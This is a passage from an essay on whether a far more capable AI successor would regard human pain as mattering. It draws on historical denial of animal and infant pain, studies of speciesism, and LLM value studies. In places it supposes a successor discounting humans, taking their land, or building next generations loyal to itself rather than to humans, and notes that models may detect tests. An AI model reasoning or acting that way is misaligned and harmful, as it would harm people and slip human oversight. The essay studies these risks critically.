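A successor deciding whether humans count morally would have a conflict of interest, since it could take their land and energy more easily if they didn't. For the same reason, courts don't let even able judges hear disputes over their own land. Chalmers thinks even digital copies of human brains might come to value other copies more than they value biological humans, because they would want to survive, as people do.

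Hoel defends a preference of this kind. He observes that a primate's suffering moves people more than an octopus's, and he thinks this is right because we should feel more sympathy for beings whose way of living is closer to our own. A successor could adopt his principle and feel more for other successors than for humans.

It is hard to predict whether greater intelligence would reduce this bias. A more intelligent mind could be better at noticing flaws in its own reasoning, but also at inventing justifications for what it wanted to do.

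A successor might also confuse moral standing with usefulness. Van Belle scores how well humanity has prepared for superintelligence, giving three pluses for the money people have invested and a minus for their reflection on moral issues and coexistence. A successor that judged humans by such a list would learn how much they had done for it, but not whether their pain matters.

Humans have a conflict of interest too, which is why McMahan distrusts the line they draw between persons and animals. They cannot fairly reject the successor's verdict as biased and then simply trust their own. A verdict against the judge's own interest deserves more trust, whoever gives it. If a successor wanted a valley and still concluded that the people living there had as good a claim to it, self-interest could not explain its conclusion. Agar's belief that humans could be outranked deserves more trust for the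 same reason, since he is human.

### Treating inferiors as one hopes to be treated

If each generation of machines designs a more capable one, a successor that looks down on humans may soon be surpassed itself. That gives it a reason to treat humans as it hopes more capable machines will treat it. Van Belle calls this principle "recurprocity" or "strategic magnanimity", and considers it a special case of the Golden Rule.

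The principle rests partly on consistency. If the successor discounts humans because they are far less capable, a later, far more capable mind could discount the successor for the same reason. The successor could not object without giving up its reason for discounting humans.

This would not trouble a successor that agreed a far greater mind would be entitled to discount it, as Agar accepts that post-persons would be entitled to discount humans. A machine that cared only about paperclips would not mind if a better paperclip maker scrapped it for parts. The successor could also believe that the last important threshold lies between humans and itself, so that no later mind could stand above it as it stands above humans. Humans who believe in a strong threshold between themselves and animals take the same view of their own position.

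Recurprocity also appeals to self-interest, but treating humans gently would lead a later mind to treat the successor gently only if something connected the two. Later minds might learn from the successor's example, for instance, as children may learn how to treat the old by watching their parents. Chalmers points out that AI systems' values may shape those of the systems they create, so the successor could try the more direct method of building a next generation that cared about its creator and not about humans. He also warns that such attempts can go wrong, which would give a cautious successor some reason to set a good example. A successor that expected to prevent anything more capable from existing would have no such reason.

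Either appeal could change how the successor acted without changing what it believed. It might free the man under the beam as a precaution, while still believing that his pain didn't matter. His leg would then be safe only as long as the successor worried about its own future.

### Minds with too little in common

People have practical and ethical reasons to respect and tolerate one another. Lawrence, Palacios-González and Harris (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence*, question whether we can safely assume that the same reasons would hold between humans and artificial persons, and that such persons would treat humans as mattering in their own right. Artificial persons might have a nature so different from ours that we could not coexist peacefully with them in the same territory.

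The article's subtitle, "The Shylock Syndrome", refers to the Jewish moneylender in *The Merchant of Venice*. Shylock asks his Christian persecutors whether Jews, like them, bleed when pricked and die when poisoned. His appeal depends on weaknesses both sides share. An artificial person that doesn't bleed and can restore itself from a backup might answer his questions differently.

A successor that is hard to injure could still understand that injury is bad for humans, so the ethical reason for respecting them need not disappear. The practical reason is less secure. People who can injure one another benefit from agreeing not to, but a successor might have nothing to fear or gain from humans. A successor that was once human would at least remember being that easy to hurt.

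Hoel makes the more radical claim that as minds become less like ours, people become less able to say what would be good or bad for those minds, until human ethics and theirs are "incommensurate", with no common measure. He says the murder of one individual would mean less than a sneeze to a mind the size of a planet, as would murder to a digital mind that can make endless copies of itself.

If Hoel is right, humans have no basis for condemning the successor's verdict or for deferring to it. Agar's student and mathematician, by contrast, are trying to answer the same question.

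His examples don't show that the gap is so wide. Ordinary human ethics can explain why deleting one of a thousand identical copies would matter less than killing a person, since much less is lost, and why it would be very bad for the planet-sized mind to be in agony. A successor that was used to restoring itself from copies might think of death as a minor inconvenience. But there is only one of the man under the beam, so thinking the same about his death would be a factual mistake.

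## How humans and current AI systems have judged less capable minds

No far more capable successor exists yet, so nobody can observe whether one would regard humans as having morally relevant experience. But humans have judged less capable beings for centuries, and some of those judgments were badly wrong. AI models have also begun to produce answers to questions about whose life matters more.

### Animals as machines

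In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes argued that animals are machines without a rational soul. He offered two tests for telling a machine from a person. The first is language, since a machine might utter words but could not arrange them to reply sensibly to whatever someone said. The second is range of ability, since a machine might do certain things better than any human but would fail at others because it did not act from understanding. Descartes thought even the dullest humans pass these tests and all animals fail them.

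Both tests concern reasoning, so anyone who concludes from them that a beaten dog feels nothing must also assume that feeling requires a rational soul. Some of Descartes's followers assumed this, and Nicolas Malebranche wrote that animals eat without pleasure and cry without pain. Historians disagree about whether Descartes went that far. In a 1649 letter to the philosopher Henry More, he wrote that nobody could prove that animals lack thought, because the human mind cannot reach into their hearts. He also accepted that animals have sensation, so far as it depends on bodily organs.

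A successor could reach the denial claim in the same way. Malebranche was a gifted philosopher who could hear dogs yelp, and he still made this mistake, so neither intelligence nor hearing the sound of pain reliably prevents it. But the Cartesians were a minority, and other intelligent people disagreed with them. Voltaire pointed out that a dissected dog has the same organs of feeling as a human, and asked whether nature had given it these organs so that it would feel nothing. His argument relies on the physical similarity between dogs and humans, so it would not persuade a successor made of silicon.

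### Surgery on newborn babies

Doctors later made a similar mistake about human babies. Before the late nineteenth century, people generally thought that babies hurt more easily than adults. Early research on the nervous system then moved medical opinion toward the mistaken view that babies are less sensitive to pain. Paul Flechsig saw that much of a newborn's nervous system lacks myelin, the fatty sheath that speeds up nerve signals, and concluded that it could not function. Nerve fibres without myelin still carry signals, though more slowly, and the signals have a shorter distance to travel in a baby.

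Fernández-Fontecha traced the denial of infant pain through the child study movement, behavioural psychology and paediatrics from 1890 to 1950 (*Infant Pain Denial*, 2025). She found that competition among these fields for recognition considerably influenced their claims about children's pain.

In a 1987 review, Anand and Hickey listed the traditional reasons for doubting that newborns feel pain. Early studies had concluded that a newborn's reactions did not involve the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Some writers had suggested that evolution might give babies a high pain threshold to protect them during birth. Others had argued that newborns may not remember painful experiences and so could not interpret pain as adults do. According to the textbook chapter *History and Overview of Neonatal Pain*, people also believed there was no need to relieve pain that a baby would not remember.

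The last two arguments both start from babies' poor memory. In one, babies can't interpret pain because they don't remember it, so perhaps they don't really feel it, which is close to the denial claim. In the other, babies do feel pain, but it doesn't matter and needs no relief because they forget it, which is the exclusion claim. A successor that remembered everything for ten thousand years could make either argument about humans.

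*Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* (Yuki, Matsunami and colleagues, 2017) cites a report from the 1980s about newborns who had surgery to close the ductus arteriosus, a blood vessel near the heart that normally shuts after birth. In 77% of cases, the baby received only a muscle relaxant, or a muscle relaxant and nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic. Muscle relaxants paralyse patients without relieving pain, so the babies couldn't struggle or grimace, which was the behaviour most likely to convince the surgeons that they felt pain.

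Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues tested the practice in *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (1987). Sixteen premature babies had the same operation, all with nitrous oxide and a muscle relaxant. Eight of them, chosen at random, also received fentanyl, a powerful painkiller. The eight without it had much larger surges of adrenaline and other stress hormones, broke down more protein on the second and third days after surgery, and had circulatory and metabolic complications. In another trial, which Yuki and colleagues describe, Anand's group studied 36 newborns having other kinds of surgery. Those who didn't receive the anaesthetic gas halothane had higher peaks of stress hormones and more complications, including stomach bleeding and irregular heartbeats.

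Neither trial measured pain. A body can release stress hormones without feeling anything, so a doctor who was convinced that newborns are unconscious could have accepted all the results. But babies who received anaesthesia recovered better, which gave even that doctor a reason to use it. Whatever a successor believed about human experience, it would have the same reason to prevent human pain only if it wanted humans to stay healthy.

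The research did not change medical practice on its own. Anand recalls, in a summary of his oral history for the Washington University School of Medicine, that his colleagues were lukewarm at first. Newspapers then attacked "disgraceful doctors" for operating on babies without anaesthesia, and later printed apologies. In *To know where we came from*, Andersen (2020) thinks that personal stories mattered as much as the findings. Jill Lawson's premature son Jeffrey had open-heart surgery in 1985 with only a muscle relaxant, and he died five months later. Lawson began a public campaign when she learned how the doctors had operated.

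Newborns had advocates whom doctors could not easily ignore. Unaugmented humans might have no such advocates among their successors, but unlike newborns, they can describe their own pain.

Doctors' beliefs about newborns' pain also explain less of how newborns were treated than one might expect. *Paediatric anaesthetists' perceptions of neonatal and infant pain* (1988) reports a survey of an association of specialists in Britain and Ireland, in which 60 of the 66 members replied. Most believed that newborns feel pain, but they were reluctant to prescribe painkillers. According to *Neonatal pain perception, management and review of practises among medical workers*, a study from Nigeria, only 13% of those surveyed thought newborns felt no pain, and a follow-up published in 1996 found that none did. The 1988 survey came out a year after the fentanyl trial, so some of the anaesthetists may have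 changed their minds only recently. But *Fetal Pain*, a review of the debate, says that many clinicians in the 1980s justified their practice by the risks of opiates, not by evidence that newborns felt no pain.

In many of these operations, the doctors thought that babies felt pain but that relieving it was too dangerous. Someone watching might have wrongly concluded that the doctors thought babies felt nothing. Humans who suffered under a successor could make the same mistake in concluding that it thought they felt nothing.

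### Octopuses and crabs

People have also recognized sentience in animals very unlike themselves. *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021) examined over 300 scientific studies for the UK's environment department. Cephalopods include octopuses and squid, and decapods include crabs and lobsters. The review's eight criteria included whether an animal has pain receptors, whether those receptors connect to certain parts of its brain, whether painkillers change its responses, and whether it balances a threat against a possible reward (CTV News, *Octopuses, lobsters and crabs are sentient beings that deserve protection*).

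In an update of the review, Schnell et al. found that octopuses met seven of the eight criteria, cuttlefish and squid met four, and nautiluses, which few scientists have studied, met one. Whenever a cephalopod didn't meet a criterion, it was because nobody had found positive evidence, and the reviewers were never confident that the animal had failed. Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022) found in *Sentience in decapod crustaceans* that true crabs met five of the criteria.

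A successor that judged humans by the criteria CTV News listed would probably recognise their pain. The criteria don't depend on how much an animal remembers, how fast it thinks or how its abilities compare with those of the scientists. Under them, missing evidence is a reason for more research, whereas the doctors who relied on Flechsig took it as proof that there was no pain. But the reviewers had to start from animals whose pain they already accepted. A successor that had never accepted the pain of any living thing might not see why painkillers or pain receptors were relevant.

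The UK government took the review's advice and broadened a bill already before Parliament. The resulting *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* defines an animal as any vertebrate other than *Homo sapiens*, any cephalopod or any decapod. Ministers can add other invertebrates, such as insects, with Parliament's approval.

This recognition gives crabs little direct protection. The Act sets up a committee that may report on whether the government has had "all due regard" to the ways its policies might harm animals as sentient beings. A minister must respond to each report within three months, not counting parliamentary breaks, but doesn't have to follow it. The committee's recommendations must respect religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage. The reviewers said nobody should boil lobsters and crabs alive, but the Act doesn't forbid it.

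The Act therefore contradicts the denial claim for crabs but lets people go on treating them almost as before. This is encouraging evidence that a successor would notice human experience, but less so that it would then treat humans well. Because the law required so little of anyone who catches, sells or eats crabs, it also doesn't show whether people would reach the same conclusion if it meant giving up a lot.

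### Seeing less mind in animals people eat

Meat is a harder test, because people who decide that farm animals suffer may have to give up something they enjoy. Brock Bastian and three colleagues studied this conflict in a 2012 article on how people deny minds to the animals they eat. According to a summary of this and related research in *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022), people seem to play down the suffering of food animals without realising it, which eases the discomfort of loving some animals while eating others. They do this more for animals they classify as food than for pets.

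Many meat-eaters apparently attribute a simpler mind to a pig because they have already decided to eat it. This reverses part of the argument for expecting a successor to discount humans, in which the judge first finds that a being has a simpler mind and then gives it less weight. A successor with the meat-eaters' habit would attribute less experience to humans the more use it had for them, and this conflict of interest makes its verdict hard to trust.

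Caviola and colleagues found something similar. They told 296 Americans about chimpanzees and cognitively impaired humans with exactly the same mental capacities, then asked them to rate those capacities from 0 to 100. 41 people still rated the chimpanzees at least five points lower than the humans. The researchers excluded these 41 people from the main analysis because they wanted to know how people judge minds that they accept are equal.

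People probably play down a pig's suffering because acknowledging it would make them uncomfortable, and a successor might not share that discomfort. If it felt no discomfort about harming humans, it would have no reason to deceive itself about their pain. It could describe that pain accurately and keep causing it, so it would be easier to argue with but no less dangerous.

### Whether species or capacity matters more to people

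Humans might give animals less moral weight because animals have simpler minds or because they aren't human. These explanations are hard to separate in ordinary life because nearly every human has greater mental capacities than nearly every animal. *Humans first* reports six studies (2,217 participants in total) that separated the two by describing unusual chimpanzees, monkeys and aliens.

One of the studies included beings more capable than people. In it, 253 Americans read about research on radically enhancing human minds and the possibility of using the same technology on chimpanzees. They then imagined a human and a chimpanzee with the same fatal disease and only enough medicine for one. Each patient had mental capacities at an animal level, a human level or an extraordinary level above the human one.

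| Which patient is more capable | Save the human | Equally right to save either | Save the chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human | 85.0% | 13.4% | 1.6% |
| Neither | 70.0% | 26.9% | 3.1% |
| The chimpanzee | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

When the chimpanzee was the more capable patient, the share of answers in its favour was 18 times as high as when the human was. Even then, nearly twice as many answers favoured the human as the chimpanzee. The bottom row averages three dilemmas, and in one of them the chimpanzee had only human-level abilities while the human had those of an animal, so the figures don't show exactly how people would choose between an ordinary human and a far superior chimpanzee.

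Participants also chose which of two humans to save, and some of these humans had extraordinary capacities. On average, 51.4% favoured the more capable human and 47.4% said that saving either was equally right. Evidently many people, but not all, think that persons are equal regardless of intelligence. This comparison would be the relevant one for a successor that had developed from a human and still counted as human.

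In another study, participants chose between humans and an imaginary alien species, the Atlans. Some participants read that a typical Atlan was as intelligent as a typical human, and others read that one was no more intelligent than a monkey. The difference had no significant effect on their choices. This counts against the idea that people protect cognitively impaired humans because humans are normally rational. Philosophers can still defend that reason as a moral principle, but most people don't appear to follow it.

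The researchers then asked 214 people what a rescuer should do when a human and an equally intelligent Atlan both need help. If the rescuer was human, 55.8% said it should help the human. If the rescuer was an Atlan, 40.1% said it should help the Atlan, 46.3% said it should flip a coin, and 13.6% said it should help the human. Many people therefore think it is acceptable for aliens to favor their own kind over humans.

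Someone can favour their own kind without believing that others matter less. Caviola and colleagues point out that parents put their children first without believing that those children have a higher moral status than other people's. A successor could likewise rescue another successor before the man under the beam and still agree that the man mattered just as much. This preference therefore doesn't amount even to the ranking claim.

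Willingness to harm one being to help another is a better test of how little people value the victim. In the last of the six studies, 57% of participants were willing to harm a monkey to help a human, but only 35.1% were willing to harm an Atlan. Participants believed that typical monkeys and typical Atlans had similar mental capacities, but they thought of the monkeys as much more like animals. Caviola and colleagues suspect a bias against animals in particular, though they call this finding exploratory. Similarly, Caviola et al. (2020) found in earlier experiments that people were more willing to harm animals than humans, even when the animals could suffer more and think better than some of the humans.

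According to these results, most people don't consistently rank beings by their mental capacity. They mainly favour their own kind, and capacity affects how strongly. A successor that treated humans by the rule humans apply to ants would have two reasons to put them second: they would be less capable and, unless it regarded them as its own kind, they would be a different kind of being. If it considered only capacity, it would be applying a principle that most people abandon when it counts against a human.

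It is unclear whether a successor would share the human preference. Caviola and colleagues suggest that it may have developed because favouring one's own group encourages cooperation within it. Upbringing also seems to matter, since children prioritise humans over animals less than adults do. Caviola, Wilks and colleagues investigated this difference in the United States and Spain in *Becoming speciesist*. A machine with no evolutionary history of rival groups and no upbringing in a human culture might never acquire the preference.

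The participants in *Humans first* were also humans, not minds far more capable than everyone in the scenarios. The studies asked whom to save or harm when two beings' needs conflict. Someone who saves the human first may still think that the chimpanzee's death matters a great deal, so none of the answers supports the exclusion claim.

### What language models say about human and animal lives

In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave some of the same dilemmas to seven large language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered every question 50 times.

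When a human and a chimpanzee with equal mental capacities needed the same medicine, all seven models were neutral. When the chimpanzee was more capable, five models chose the chimpanzee and two stayed neutral. When the human was more capable, every model except Llama 4 Maverick chose the human, and more decisively than people had. Nearly all the models also favoured the more capable of two humans.

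In these dilemmas, which came from a *Humans first* study, the models never had to choose between an ordinary human and something cleverer. Even the more capable chimpanzee had only some language and could make only basic plans. The answers look like a pure ranking by capacity, which would give the medicine to a successor before a human, but the study didn't test whether the models would apply the ranking in that case.

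In another test, the models seemed to follow a different rule. They could rescue only one of two sinking boats, and they nearly always saved one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs. Their preference for humans was stronger than that of American adults, and much stronger than that of children aged five to nine. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that capacity explains this result too, because the models may rate a human's mind as far more advanced than a dog's. The number of years each passenger had left to live might also have affected their choices. But if capacity is the explanation, the gap between a human and a dog was enough to outweigh a hundred lives, which is a worrying precedent for humans if the gap between them and a more capable successor is even larger.

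In a third test, researchers asked four models to finish sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. When the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, the models continued without objecting 59.4% of the time on average. When it was a cat, dog or dolphin, they refused 95% of the time. Pigs are probably not much less intelligent or sensitive than cats, so the difference comes from Western eating habits rather than the animals' capacity or sentience.

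The models ranked by cognitive capacity when the question specified it, by species or presumed capacity in the boat dilemmas, and by custom when they completed sentences. The experiments show little about whether they also rank by sentience. The chimpanzee dilemmas held the capacity to suffer constant, so they could not show what a model would do if the less intelligent patient was in greater pain. If the capacity to feel is enough for moral consideration, that comparison matters most for humans facing a successor.

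The apparent ranking by capacity may also come from the wording of the dilemmas. They describe the patients by little more than species and capability, and Jotautaitė and colleagues acknowledge that this may have led the models to give capacity more weight. Another trait, such as height, might have had a similar effect if the dilemmas had stressed it. The questionnaires were also probably in the models' training data, and the newest models may have detected that they were being tested.

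Researchers can also infer what a model values from consistent patterns across many of its choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, uses models' preferences to compute utilities, numbers that represent how strongly a model prefers one outcome to another. These utilities can be used to calculate *exchange rates* between lives. If a model were indifferent between saving one person of one kind and ten of another, the rate would be ten to one. The model might have this rate because it gives one group a higher moral status, expects members of that group to live longer, or has absorbed a prejudice, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

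Mazeika and colleagues argue that the values they found are coherent and do more than repeat biases in the training data. Even if they are right, coherent values can still come from other people. A woman who grew up in a strict sect may hold its doctrines sincerely and apply them consistently, but an outsider would still learn more from her opinions about the sect than about what intelligent people in general believe. Developers train language models on human writing, then train them further to give answers that people approve of. The idea that a more capable patient should come first is common in human writing, especially in moral philosophy.

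Another difference is that a successor judging humans would have a stake in the answer. The models were advising on a choice between two other beings and would have gained nothing from either answer.

The scores of 17 models tested by Jotautaitė and colleagues don't suggest that concern for less capable beings rises automatically as models improve. The test used 1,003 statements that treat animals as things to use, such as a remark about how soft a pigskin jacket is. On average, the models recognised 86% of the statements as speciesist but judged only 34% to be morally wrong. More capable models were not consistently better at recognising the statements or more likely to condemn them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet condemned 30%, while its successors Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 condemned 19% and 21%. Llama 3.3 condemned about 53%, and the newer Llama 4 Maverick about 43%. A low score isn't necessarily a moral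 failing, since many thoughtful people see nothing wrong with leather.

All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much more capable ones that might answer differently. But the newer models were also trained on human writing, and hardly anyone who writes about human pain doubts that it exists or matters, so a model that agrees may only be repeating its training data. A successor trained mainly on the records of other machines might never have encountered that view.
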